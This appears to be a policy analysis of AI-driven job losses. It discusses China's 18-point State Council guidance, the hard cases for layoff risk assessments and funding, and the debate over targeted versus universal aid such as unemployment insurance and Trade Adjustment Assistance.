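China's plan is meant to take effect before layoffs happen. In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued 18 points of guidance on AI and employment. Zhang and Fan (2026) report in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects. The guidance urges companies to give affected employees advance notice and help finding new work.

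A summary that the Chinese news organization Caixin published with the article lists further measures. Officials would encourage AI first in dangerous jobs and those with too few workers, and be cautious in industries that employ many people. The measures also include surveys to track job losses and an "unemployment buffer period" for displaced workers.

Advance notice of layoffs has the best support from past evidence, because it shortened unemployment in Sweden. It also costs little compared with years of benefits, but it probably helps most when other employers are hiring.

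The risk assessments could be difficult to carry out because Chinese officials would have to predict layoffs. American officials struggled even to decide whether imports had caused past layoffs. An assessment might work for a driverless taxi fleet in one city, where the number of drivers at risk is fairly clear, but it would be of little use for an accounting program that thousands of firms install without seeking approval.

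Caution about automating industries with many workers resembles the economists' case for gradual automation. But officials might protect factory and warehouse jobs, which are easy to count, while office automation goes unnoticed. Foreign competitors could also undercut protected firms, which would then cut jobs anyway.

Funding may be the plan's weakest point, because the guidance leaves open who will pay for the buffer period, retraining and income support. China has faced this problem before, when many struggling state firms could not pay their share of the cost of re-employment centers. Unlike a profitable internet company that replaces staff with AI, a small call-center operator that loses its contracts to an AI service could not afford to support its displaced workers.

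### Whether workers should have to prove the cause

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that governments should now adopt policies that help workers, even though the speed and size of AI job losses are uncertain. Trade Adjustment Assistance supports the case for acting early, because it helped nobody for its first seven years. Training capacity also takes time to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of mass displacement could find courses full when people need them.

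Governments that act early risk choosing the wrong people to help. The Argument gives the example of radiologists. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said nobody should train for the job because AI would soon do it, yet demand for radiologists has since grown. A subsidy to retrain them would have wasted money. The article therefore recommends strengthening unemployment insurance, which helps people whatever the reason for the layoff, and rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

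The layoff figures strengthen that argument. Under a federal aid program for workers whose employers named AI as the cause, about thirty times as many announced cuts would have qualified in May 2026 as in October, by Challenger's count, although the work AI could do had hardly changed. Employers could also decide who got help by how they explained the layoffs, and a company that feared bad publicity might blame the economy instead.

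An investigator might not do better. If a publisher dismisses ten illustrators, AI may have taken over their work, readers may have switched to AI-made videos, or managers may have needed the money for software. It is unclear which of these should count. Meanwhile, the illustrators would wait, as many displaced factory workers did for months or years.

Parts of Anthropic's framework would face the same difficulty. Its main tool, unemployment insurance, requires no proof of what caused a layoff. But the framework also proposes targeted aid for industries with severe AI-driven displacement and early access to investment accounts for workers in the most exposed occupations, so officials would have to decide who qualified. Using a published list of occupations would be quicker than investigating each layoff, but it would be arbitrary, as the difference between the counts of 6.1 million and 3.3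 million vulnerable workers shows.

The main advantage of targeted aid is that a government can afford to give each recipient more. Trade Adjustment Assistance cost about $27,000 per participant in its later years. Spending that much on each of the roughly 2.5 million people displaced in a typical recent year would cost about $67 billion a year, around a hundred times what the program spent. Universal aid will therefore usually be smaller per person, unless it recovers much of its cost, as wage insurance does.

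Unemployment insurance also doesn't cover everyone who is out of work. Workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI are taking longer than others to find new ones, so their benefits can run out first. Graduates who have never been hired get nothing, even though AI seems to have affected hiring first. Most self-employed people aren't covered either, including many of the freelancers whose projects AI agents can now complete.
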